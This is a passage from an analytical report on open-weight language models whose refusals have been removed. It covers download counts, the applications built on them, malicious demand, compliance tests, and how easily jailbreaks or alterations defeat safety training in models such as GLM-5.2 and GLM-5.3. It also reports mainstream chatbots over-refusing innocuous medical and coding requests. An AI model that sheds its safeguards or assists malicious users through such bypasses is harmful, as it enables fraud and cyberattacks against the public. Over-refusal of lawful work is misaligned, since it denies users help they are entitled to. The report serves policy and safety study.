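The middle column comes from 10a Labs. The right-hand column comes from Lambert and Brand, except the September 2025 figure, which The Decoder took from a Stanford analysis of fine-tuned models. 10a Labs includes compressed copies, while Lambert and Brand leave out many of them and all models with five or fewer downloads. These differences might explain part of the gap between the columns, but they would have to be large to reverse it.

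People have ordinary reasons to start from Qwen. A Hugging Face report quoted in Fortune (2026) calls it "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to fine-tune. Fortune adds that popularity is self-reinforcing, as each new adaptation brings in more users. According to Hugging Face (2026), most of the trending models created in 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese ones.

Sokhansanj found a similar shift in his own data. Qwen's share of altered models rose from 16.6 percent before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterwards, and Gemma's rose from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. He suggests that makers choose Qwen because it handles many languages and has good fine-tuning instructions, and Gemma because Google publishes it in several sizes to suit different computers, reasons that are unrelated to how often the original models refuse.

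Microsoft's Phi may be an exception. Its share fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions, and Sokhansanj suspects that its refusals are harder to remove. If so, Microsoft's training may have discouraged makers from altering Phi, but they may also have lost interest for other reasons.

Even if makers clearly preferred one model family, that preference would be hard to interpret. People have more reason to remove refusals from a strict model than from one that seldom refuses, so a family with many altered copies could be popular, strict, or both.

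### What people build with them

To find out how people use these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of altered models, terms for likely applications and topic tags. The search produced 44,705 candidates, which classification narrowed to 1,643 applications that include a refusal-removed model, recommend one or use one by default.

General chatbots make up 37 percent of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents account for 16 percent each, and the rest include erotic role-play and coding tools. Most are obscure, and together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of roughly seven each. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 applications that use models from one maker, whose 192 altered models others have often copied.

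10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they are meant for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The last category is vague and could cover material that is merely explicit. Only nine of the 1,643 applications are dedicated malware generators.

The other 1,232 applications were all classed as "ambiguous", and there was no class for harmless software. A program that summarises documents could therefore be grouped with a tool for breaking into networks that its developer describes as security testing. The 25 percent is best read as the share of developers who make a harmful purpose plain. A careful criminal is unlikely to publish the code on GitHub. The search also undercounts applications in Chinese and Japanese, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a query.

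One family of altered models powers 499 of the applications, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the local runner Ollama, whose library includes the family by default, so a developer can install it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications, while only 14 percent refer to a direct download from Hugging Face. The family's maker is also unusually productive, with 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face.

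The timing also suggests that supply was not the main constraint. Developers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool existed, so an increase in altered models that started in November cannot have caused the acceleration.

10a Labs credits the growth of Ollama's library instead. The timing fits, but interest in open-weight models generally was rising over the same period. 10a Labs did not count similar applications built on ordinary models, so its data can't show whether applications built on refusal-removed models grew any faster, or how many malicious developers chose an original release or a closed service.

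### Cheap removal and the choice of model

Saxe and Uren argue that refusals are so easy to remove that a malicious user can more or less ignore them and choose a model by ability. 10a Labs' findings fit the claim about easy removal well. More than a thousand accounts have altered models, including models from all the leading open-weight families, and redistributors convert the results for home computers at no charge. In the formula from the previous section, *R* is close to zero for anyone content with a small, popular model.

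The findings give less support to the second half. Many developers seem to take whichever altered model is easiest to install, rather than the best one their computers can run. One developer built two offensive hacking tools on an altered version of Mixtral, a Mistral model released before Llama 3. Here *k*, the cost of getting and running a model, seems to matter at least as much as *q*, the chance it can do the job.

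This may be because most of these applications don't need a very capable model. Nearly any model can keep up a conversation or write a passable story, so a developer has little reason to look for a better one. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the easiest to run on a laptop, account for 41 percent of the altered models 10a Labs found. These figures have little bearing on the long, complicated intrusions that worry Saxe, which require more capable models.

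In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found refusal-removed versions of two more capable models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, on Hugging Face. GLM-5.3 is from the same line as the model that alarmed Saxe. Although the copies are free, users still have to pay for the machines needed to run a model too large for a home computer.

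## What download counts show and what downloaders want

Hubs hold thousands of models with refusals removed, but many may have hardly any users. To find out which models people want, researchers mostly rely on Hugging Face's download counts, which measure requests for files. Researchers have to make several assumptions to estimate the number of users from these counts, and more to estimate how many of those users are malicious.

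### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures a model's downloads by counting every request for certain "query files", by default a small configuration file. A model's page can hold dozens of files, so counting requests for all of them would count a single download many times. Requests for details about a query file also count, even if the file itself isn't downloaded. A program that checks for a newer version each time it starts could therefore keep adding to the count long after its owner downloaded the model.

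Quantized copies for home computers usually come in a format called GGUF, and Hugging Face counts requests for every GGUF file. Redistributors often put several versions of a model on one page, each compressed by a different amount. Someone who downloads all ten files from a page adds ten to the count, though Hugging Face expects most people to download only one.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all requests from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. Model figures include repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Only organisations on a corporate plan can pay extra for detailed logs of their own models, with scrambled codes in place of names and addresses. When James asked in *Analytics for model downloads* who was using a model with a million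 downloads, Hugging Face replied that for privacy reasons it does not log which user downloads which model.

The counts also contain errors. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the hub was not counting downloads of a model made in two standard ways. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak had the opposite problem. Jodiak's private model showed about 11 downloads, although jodiak had never run it. Hugging Face said that its own hosted service was raising the count by loading the model in the background.

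Even the all-time totals sometimes fall, although they should never decrease. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, whose total fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June. Hugging Face called this a known issue but did not give a cause.

Researchers with access to the hub's internal records have a better measure. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, per model, per day, which removes most accidental repeats but not daily downloads onto rented machines. Their main analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. One popular program for running models, for instance, automatically downloads the same small, outdated model during routine tests.

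Hugging Face's download counts miss a good deal of use, such as installs from Ollama's library. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,826 of the 11,598 models it studied, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other hubs.

A hosted service may add only one download to a model's count however many customers use the model there, and the use this hides is mostly of ordinary models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one refusal-removed model among the 529 available in October 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers. Hosting therefore makes ordinary models look less popular than they are. Automatic traffic has the opposite effect, since developers probably test their software on well-known original releases more often than on altered copies. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

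### How popular altered models are

Sokhansanj's study found 8,608 repositories of altered models, published by 1,303 accounts over more than two years. By 9 September 2025, they had 43.1 million downloads in total. That was only slightly more than one mid-sized original model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million at about the same time.

Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the repositories. If these were downloaded as often as the rest, they would add about 4.6 million downloads, too few to change the total much. Sokhansanj's broad search terms create more uncertainty, because they may have picked up models that don't belong in the total.

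Longpre and colleagues report 1.7 billion downloads across the whole hub up to August 2025. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million would be about 2.5 percent of that. The real share is probably lower, because his figure includes repeat downloads and theirs mostly doesn't. Their total also covers image generators, speech models and the small models that search engines use to compare texts, so the altered share would be higher among chatbots alone.

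The top five accounts receive 60.6 percent of the altered models' downloads, the top ten 76.8 percent and the top twenty 85.8 percent. The remaining 1,283 accounts share about 6.1 million downloads, an average of fewer than 5,000 each. The study's abstract gives 60.6 percent as the share of the top 5 percent of providers, but that would be about 65 accounts, which cannot be right if twenty already have 85.8 percent.

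This concentration could mean that users have found the altered models that work best, or that they take whatever appears first in a search. Knowing whether people download the more compliant altered models more often would help, but Sokhansanj measured compliance for only 20 altered models, which is too few to tell.

Sokhansanj's estimate of how many downloads go to quantized copies looks too low. He puts their share at 10.1 percent, or about 4.3 million downloads across all accounts. But the account with the most repositories, which appears to convert other people's models in bulk, had 9.2 million downloads by itself. He worked out each model's precision from its labels and treated unlabeled models as unquantized, so he probably missed many quantized copies. If their share is well over a tenth, private use at home is a larger part of the demand than his estimate suggests.

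### When an ordinary model counts as uncensored

Lin and colleagues used data from July 2025, two months earlier. Their 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That is four times Sokhansanj's total, though they included only a third more models.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Sokhansanj looked for models that had been modified to refuse less. Lin and colleagues counted any model that lacks proper filtering and safeguards, whether someone removed them or the developer never added them. They searched for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 mainstream model families.

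As a result, ordinary releases dominate the top of their list. The ten most downloaded models have 85 million downloads, 47 percent of the total:

| Models among the ten most downloaded | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Three versions of Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, as released | 42.5 million |
| Four models from the research group EleutherAI, as released | 30.1 million |
| Three chat models that other developers built on earlier releases | 12.5 million |

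EleutherAI's models date from 2021, before developers commonly trained models to refuse, and Mistral AI published the first Mistral 7B with no moderation mechanisms. These models therefore had few or no refusals to remove. One of the EleutherAI models, with 125 million parameters, is too small to hold a sensible conversation, yet it has 5.7 million downloads. Most of these downloads more likely came from students and automatic software tests than from people looking for a chatbot that never refuses.

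Without the top ten, the total falls to about 94 million and the average to about 8,100. That total is still twice Sokhansanj's, and other ordinary releases further down the list may account for some of it. The method can also label a model uncensored when it does refuse harmful requests. When Lin and colleagues checked the results, they found that it had mislabelled Llama 3.2 1B in this way, even though Meta had given the model safety training. The error occurred because the model's description contained a warning about unpredictable output.

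The average download count is a poor guide to a typical model, because only 7.9 percent of the models have more than 10,000 downloads, while 25 have more than a million each.

Models that never had refusals are still worth including, because a malicious user who wants a permissive model has no reason to care how it became permissive. WormGPT, for example, reportedly ran on one of the EleutherAI models in the table. Lin and colleagues' definition is therefore better than Sokhansanj's for studying whether misuse is concentrated on permissive models. But downloads of an old, general-purpose release are even weaker evidence that users want permissiveness than downloads of a model labelled "uncensored". Sokhansanj's total is therefore the better measure of demand for models without refusals, while Lin and colleagues' total is closer to a measure of how widely such models have spread.

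### From downloads to malicious downloads

Suppose that people have downloaded altered models 43 million times and ordinary models 1.7 billion times, and that 5 percent of the altered downloads are malicious. How much of the malicious demand goes to altered models then depends on the malicious share of ordinary downloads:

| | If 0.1% of ordinary downloads are malicious | If 0.5% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
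| Malicious downloads of altered models | 2.15 million | 2.15 million |
| Malicious downloads of ordinary models | 1.7 million | 8.5 million |
| Altered models' share of malicious downloads | 56% | 20% |

Most malicious downloaders take an altered model in the first case, as people who worry about permissive models would expect, but four out of five take an ordinary one in the second. The two cases differ by four ordinary downloads in every thousand, and no one could detect that difference from download counts.

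There are about 39.5 downloads of ordinary models for each download of an altered one. Given that ratio, the altered models' share of malicious downloads depends only on how much more common malicious users are among people who download altered models than among people who download ordinary ones. If they are *m* times as common, the share is *m* ÷ (*m* + 39.5). In the table, *m* is 50 in the first case and 10 in the second. The share is half when *m* is 39.5.

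Changing the definition changes the answer about as much. Replacing 43 million with Lin and colleagues' 179 million, and keeping everything else the same, raises the altered share from 56 to 84 percent in the first case and from 20 to 51 percent in the second. But applying the same 5 percent to this larger total would be a mistake, because it would treat people who download Mistral 7B as if they were looking for an uncensored model.

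The number of malicious downloads also doesn't show how much harm results. One fraudster may download a single model and use it to defraud thousands of people, while another may download twenty, try each briefly and give up.

### What makers say their models are for

Download totals don't show why people download a model, so the next best evidence is the uses that makers advertise. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 models for words indicating ten kinds of use. They found at least one use for 97 percent of the models, and a manual check of 100 models agreed with the search results for 93 of them.

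| Declared use | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
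| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about a quarter of the models have several declared uses. Models for sex and fiction far outnumber those for anything related to hacking. The coding and cybersecurity rows together make up at most 11 percent of the total, and the share meant for crime must be much smaller because ordinary programmers and security testers use such models too.

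Lin and colleagues call all ten of these "malicious functionalities", which is too broad a use of "malicious". Adult fiction is lawful in many countries, and a nurse may have good reasons to ask about anatomy. Lin and colleagues have some grounds for concern about adult role-play, since users of one role-play service wrote prompts that described child sexual abuse. But most of the category may be lawful, and the figures don't show how much is.

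The table counts models, so it shows little about how many people want each kind. About three-quarters of the models are compressed copies, which tend to carry over the original's description. Makers also word their descriptions to attract users. Someone who wants customers for a hacking model has reason to call it a cybersecurity assistant, and someone with no particular use in mind may just write "uncensored". The "uncensored" category is the largest, and its models could be meant for any of the uses in the other categories.

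### What people do with open-weight models

Hosting services can see more than hubs because requests pass through their computers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of this kind, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenRouter's customers sent and received. By late 2025 about a third of this traffic went to open-weight models. Role-play made up about 52 percent of the open-weight traffic, followed by programming at 15 to 20 percent.

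Role-play here covers text games, invented characters and interactive stories. Across all models, open-weight and closed, the study's classifier labelled 15.4 percent of role-play text as adult. If the same proportion holds for open-weight models alone, adult role-play makes up about 8 percent of their traffic.

The true figure could well be higher. OpenRouter labeled the requests by running an automatic classifier on a sample of about 0.25 percent, drawn from customers who had agreed to share their data in return for a discount. People who want to keep their writing private have a reason to decline the discount. The classifier also read only the first thousand characters of each prompt, and a story may not become explicit until much later.

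Tokens measure the amount of text. A long role-play conversation may use far more of them than a short question, so 52 percent of the tokens does not mean 52 percent of the users.

The researchers suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play partly because these models have fewer content filters. This is plausible, and it fits the fall in closed models' share of role-play from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent late that year. However, 42 percent is still a large share for models that supposedly obstruct role-play. Price may explain much of the shift, since the researchers class role-play as a cheap, high-volume use whose customers are sensitive to cost.

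Almost all of this role-play must have used original releases, because OpenRouter offered hardly any altered models. Many people who want fewer restrictions on fiction evidently get enough freedom from an unaltered open-weight model. Those who don't are probably overrepresented among downloaders of altered models, which would explain why the makers of those models advertise role-play so heavily.

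OpenRouter's customers are not typical of everyone who uses open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it because its range of models and user base are limited. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that people most often run small models on their own machines, where no hosting service can see them. Anyone who wants an altered model for secret purposes is likely to run it locally too.

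A few of those private machines are visible because their owners set them up carelessly. In a 293-day scan of the internet, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 computers running Ollama that would accept requests from anyone. The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1 percent, had standing instructions written to override a model's safeguards.

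This is limited evidence against the idea that private users mostly want models without refusals. The instructions were visible on only some of the machines, so 201 is a minimum. Someone who has installed a model with its refusals removed also has little need for such instructions. And the ranking of families counts an altered Llama as a Llama, so it doesn't show how many of the models were altered.

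According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5 percent of these could enable harmful activity. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind the research, described the use of these machines as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

The malicious share of ordinary downloads is almost certainly lower than 7.5 percent, because "could potentially enable" is a loose standard, some of the models may themselves have been altered, and people who leave a server open to the internet are an unusual sample of users. The figure still suggests that the share might be well above 0.1 or 0.5 percent, in which case altered models would matter less. At 7.5 percent, they could account for no more than a quarter of malicious downloads, even if everyone who downloaded one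 meant harm.

### Refusals that get in the way of lawful work

Some people look for a more permissive model after an ordinary one refuses a reasonable request. NPR reports that users of mainstream chatbots complain about refusals of innocuous requests. Such refusals probably help explain the 390 models in Lin and colleagues' study that advertise medical advice or anatomy, and many of the 807 that advertise unrestricted coding. Lin and colleagues note that requests on these subjects are more likely to be refused, and that developers made these models to get around the refusals.

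Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff investigating the July 2026 break-in had to submit large numbers of real attack commands from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the safeguards on closed models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which helped them finish in hours a job that would usually take days.

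They used the original release, and it was permissive enough, possibly because it ran without the separate filters of a closed service. Such filters might block an attack log that the model itself would process. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It also valued keeping the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys it contained, on its own machines. Lawful and malicious users both choose open-weight models for privacy, whether or not those models refuse requests.

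Other security teams may need more help than an original release will give. Someone who tests a company's defences has to write working attacks as well as read them, and writing them is closer to what developers train models to refuse. The 413 models for offensive cybersecurity suggest there is demand for this help, but Lin and colleagues could not distinguish the testers from criminals who want the same help.

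People also alter models to remove political censorship. The second most liked model in Lin and colleagues' study, with 2,167 likes, is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer questions on which the Chinese original follows the government's line. It is too large for a home computer and is not among the ten most downloaded, so some people may have liked it more because they approved of the project than because they intended to use it. In Sokhansanj's tests, original Chinese releases frequently responded to prompts he had based on China's content rules, though less often than Western releases did. This may also limit demand for retrained versions.

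### How much of the demand is criminal

None of these sources includes a direct estimate of how many downloaders mean harm. The closest substitute is the share of published software with a harmful purpose, which two studies of GitHub have estimated. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications that used models from their list and judged 14 of them, or 6 percent, to be malicious. 10a Labs put the share at 25 percent in a later, larger search.

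The studies looked for different things. The 14 malicious applications that Lin and colleagues found were all for role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, while 10a Labs' category included hacking, fraud and malware. Lin and colleagues also searched for software built on every model in their list, including those that never had refusals, which may have brought in more harmless projects. Neither figure describes downloaders, most of whom never publish any software.

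Even so, the 6 and 25 percent figures could lead to very different conclusions. If they were the percentages of altered downloads that were malicious, and 0.5 percent of ordinary downloads were malicious, altered models would account for 23 percent of malicious downloads using the lower figure and 56 percent using the higher.

The evidence on motives is more consistent. Makers of altered models advertise adult fiction far more often than hacking, OpenRouter traffic includes a lot of role-play, and lawful users have several other reasons to want fewer refusals. Weidmann is therefore probably right that most demand for these models is lawful, at least by number of downloads.

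The lawful demand can still cause harm, because a model altered for one purpose often works for others. In Sokhansanj's tests, original releases complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing script, while altered models complied with more than 75 percent. People who want unrestricted fiction provide an audience for those who make and redistribute altered models, and fraudsters can download the same models.

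## Whether a developer's safety training affects which models are misused

Training a model to refuse more can send malicious users to other models only if the extra strictness survives alteration, or if many malicious users never use an altered copy. Researchers have tested altered models several times, and the results give developers little reason to be confident that this approach will work. Other tests show that some recent releases refuse so few requests for certain kinds of work that a malicious user has no reason to alter them.

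### Three tests of compliance

Three groups have put harmful requests both to models without working refusals and to models that still had them.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | Orr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without working refusals | 20 | 84 | 6 |
| Models with refusals | 5 | 22 | the same 6, before alteration |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 55 | 110 |
| Compliance rate with refusals | 19.2% | 23.1% | low |
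| Compliance rate without | 80.0% | 69.3% | 96–100% |

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj had an AI model draft the test requests and then edited them by hand. He avoided published test sets because developers may have trained altered models on them, which would inflate the results. All but three of his requests were plain questions with no jailbreak attempt. He counted partial answers as compliance, but not nonsense or errors. From each family he favoured large, recent altered models that would still run on high-end home hardware, so the 20 he chose are closer to what a well-equipped user would pick than to a typical download.

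The sample included only five original releases. One of them, DeepSeek's retrained version of a Qwen model, complied with 39 percent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. Alibaba's own Qwen releases were among the strictest tested. The gap between 19 and 80 percent is still far too wide to be due to chance in a small sample.

Lin and colleagues ran their test to check that the models they had labelled uncensored really were. They drew 48 such models and added the 58 parent models from which other people had made them, for a total of 106. Only 22 of the 106 had working safeguards, so 36 of the 58 parents must have counted as uncensored too. Most of the people who made the altered models had therefore started from one with few refusals left to remove. This means the 69 percent describes permissive models in general more than the effect of alteration.

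Their scoring was also crude. A reply counted as compliance if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases, so nonsense could count as compliance, and a reply that began with an apology and then gave the answer could count as a refusal. The second error may be common, since 15 percent of all replies in the terrorism benchmark that Hadley describes in *Guardrails Under Test* gave a warning or refusal followed by the full content.

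This may help explain why the uncensored models Lin and colleagues studied complied with 89 percent of requests about malware but only 40 percent of requests for adult content, even though adult fiction is among the uses the models' makers advertise most. Characters in a story sometimes say things that look like a refusal, which could have lowered the figure for adult content, but this is only a guess.

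The study by Orr, the chief technology officer of Alice, is the best designed to isolate the effect of altering a model. Alice removed the refusals from six models itself and gave each model the same requests before and after, on subjects from chemical weapons to phishing. Alice sells AI safety services, so it benefits from an alarming result, but the results of Hadley's pilot are consistent with Alice's. The pilot's two models with refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

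The three compliance rates are not directly comparable, partly because they depend heavily on who judges whether a model has complied. Sokhansanj tried five AI models as judges before settling on GPT-5, and the weakest agreed with him only 68 percent of the time. The skill of the person altering the model probably matters too. Alice made fresh copies with a current tool, while Sokhansanj tested copies that various makers had already published, and on average those still failed to answer a fifth of his requests.

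### How much of the original strictness survives

Orr concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training has no apparent effect on the result. One of the six models went from refusing every request to answering every request. But Orr also reports that all six originals refused consistently, so there was little difference in strictness to test. Every altered model scored between 96 and 100 percent, which would make a small lasting effect hard to see. The experiment shows that strict training can fail completely, but it is weaker evidence that strictness never makes a difference.

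Sokhansanj's results are mixed. The original Llama release was strict, and its altered versions were among the least compliant altered models, as one would expect if some strictness survived. But the original Qwen releases refused even more, and their altered versions were among the most compliant. The altered models came from many makers who used different methods, so he could not separate the effect of the developer's training from that of the maker's skill. Young (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that safety training's resistance to removal varied by model family and did not rise uniformly with newer releases.

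Resistance also has to hold against everyone who tries to remove a model's refusals, because redistributors will copy a single successful version. Suppose each maker who tries has a 30 percent chance of removing the refusals almost completely. If ten makers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If better training cuts each maker's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is still 65 percent, and with thirty makers it is 96 percent. Partial resistance should therefore protect an obscure model better than a popular one, but malicious users have more reason to want the popular one.

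The protection from safety training may not last long for popular models. Hadley writes that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

A developer's safety training matters more to people who use a model as released. They include casual users who don't know that altered copies exist, and customers who rent access to a large model from a hosting company. Hosting companies offer very few altered models, so these customers mostly get models with that training intact. This is probably the best reason to think that strict training still keeps some malicious users away.

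Malicious users can lie about what they want. Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models requests with the same technical content but different stated purposes. The models complied 17 percent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two of the models had been modified to remove refusals, which raises both figures a little, but the difference comes from the other models. The test was also easy for the models, because each request was a single exchange with no second attempt after a refusal.

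In the earlier example of the formula, the strong, strict model complied 20 percent of the time and scored 7, well below the weak, permissive model's 22. If falsely claiming to be a researcher raises compliance to 40 percent, the strict model scores 19 without being altered. The altered version still scores 37, but a user who can't run it loses much less by using the original.

Refusals also varied by subject. Models in the pilot refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suspects that developers trained their models on the questions they expected. A model that refuses most requests on commonly tested subjects can therefore still help with much of a terrorist group's day-to-day work.

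### Willingness and ability

Compliance tests measure whether a model will try to help, which is *a* in the formula. They provide much less evidence about *q*, the chance that the help works. Lin and colleagues also had two AI models rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Uncensored models averaged about 4.2 and safeguarded ones less than 2. But nobody tested the instructions, and a reply can look dangerous even if it is wrong.

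Hadley's team compared the models' replies with what a competent person could find through ordinary web searches. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond this public information, and nine gave accurate operational detail. Only two of the 27 had had their refusals removed, so seven or more unaltered models were able and willing to give such detail at least once.

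Altering a model to remove its refusals adds little to its skill. Young cites an experiment in which this raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, altered coding models complied with requests to plant flaws in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Sokhansanj found no consistent relationship between size and compliance. A small altered model can therefore comply as often as a large one and be much less useful, so the compliance rate alone is a poor guide to which model a serious offender would choose.

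It is harder to say whether alteration makes a model less able. Standard ability tests are better evidence than the low rate of nonsense replies in Sokhansanj's experiment. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that alteration hardly changed most general scores but lowered scores on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A widely downloaded altered copy of a 27-billion-parameter model has since shown the same pattern, losing less than one point out of 100 on a broad test of academic knowledge and about six on the misconceptions test.

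A loss of that size would hardly affect someone writing fraudulent messages, but it could matter to someone who depends on technical answers and can't check them. Even so, these losses are much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where the altered model had to lose two-fifths of its ability before the user preferred a weaker one. Losses may be larger for the biggest models, where Hadley says that removal is uncertain and in many cases makes the model perform worse.

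Jailbreaks can also reduce the quality of an answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that publicly known jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the model's replies. A test that counts only refusals would not measure this loss of detail and might record the jailbreak as a success.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

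If removing refusals leaves a model's abilities mostly intact, a developer could instead limit those abilities by filtering the training data. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model still has to train it on the missing material, which is much harder than downloading a copy with its refusals already removed.

Whether developers act before or after training seems to matter. They can also try to erase harmful knowledge from a trained model, which is called "unlearning", but a little retraining can reverse this too. Bengio and colleagues consider it more robust to filter the training data beforehand, mainly because of O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biological hazards.

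Filtering has several limits:

- It appears to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, so there is no particular body of knowledge to leave out. For the same reason, filtering would probably do little about fraudulent messages.
- Training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything.
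- Where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in hacking, a developer who removes too much will lose customers.

Users can also get around data filtering without changing a model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, O'Brien's team found that a model with no training on biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. Many models can now search the web, so a filtered model may be able to look up what it never learned. Human experts search their own subjects better than beginners do, and this may also be true of models, in which case filtering would keep some of its value. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and no safeguard yet prevents users from adding search tools to open-weight models.

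Despite these limits, filtering is more likely than refusal training to change which model a malicious user picks. Suppose filtering cuts the altered strong model's chance of doing a particular task from 0.55 to 0.1. Its score falls from 37 to 1 (0.8 × 0.1 × 100 − 7), and the user switches to the weak permissive model, which scores 22. If the developer had instead added more refusals, and a maker had removed them as usual, the score would have stayed at about 37.

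The same example shows that one developer can achieve little alone. The user still has an option worth 22, and would have a better one if another developer had published an equally strong unfiltered model. Filtering would reduce misuse of the filtered model, but much of that misuse would move to other models.

Moonshot AI left cyber-related data out of the model it released in October 2026, which could provide a test outside the laboratory. If hacking tools that use Moonshot's models stay with the older ones, that would suggest that filtering affects malicious users' choices. However, developers often keep using an old model because their software already works with it, so the filtering might not be the reason.

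### Models that are permissive from the start

Some open-weight models refuse so little as released that a malicious user gains almost nothing by removing their refusals. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a partial example. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, over as many as 300 steps.

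GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. The test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how useful the answers were.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, set it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, and the difference is probably due to wording. CAISI stated a malicious purpose in its 30 requests because so much security work is also lawful, while the ten longer tasks had no such framing. A model that refuses mainly when someone admits to bad intentions will do much better on the first kind of test.

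GLM-5.2 may have been right not to refuse the longer tasks, since security testers need the same help. But a criminal who doesn't mention their purpose can get any help that a tester can.

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed American models can't show whose safety training is better, because some of the American models' refusals may have come from separate filters. CAISI tested those models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers had set up, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. The test is still a fair comparison of what a malicious user would face when choosing between them.

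Separate safeguards don't guarantee refusals either. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was running it as a service and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

Z.ai appeared to take more care with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had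 trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training remains in a copy that someone runs privately.

GLM-5.3's safety training does not seem to have withstood attacks well. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the contrast favors their employer. They also compared an open-weight model with closed ones protected by more than refusal training. Even so, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 make its successor's low resistance easy to believe.

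If the 64 to 100 percent figure is about right, an attacker who wants help with hacking can get nearly as much cooperation from the original release as from a typical altered copy. An altered copy saves some effort with prompts, but using one means trusting an unknown maker not to have damaged the model, so some attackers will reasonably choose the original.

CAISI warns that its results are a lower bound, since it tested only what users could obtain through prompts and did not remove any refusals. Even if a model passes every such test, users may remove its refusals within a week of release. A poor result is more informative because it shows that even an unskilled user can get help from the model as released.

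### Why counts of altered copies can mislead

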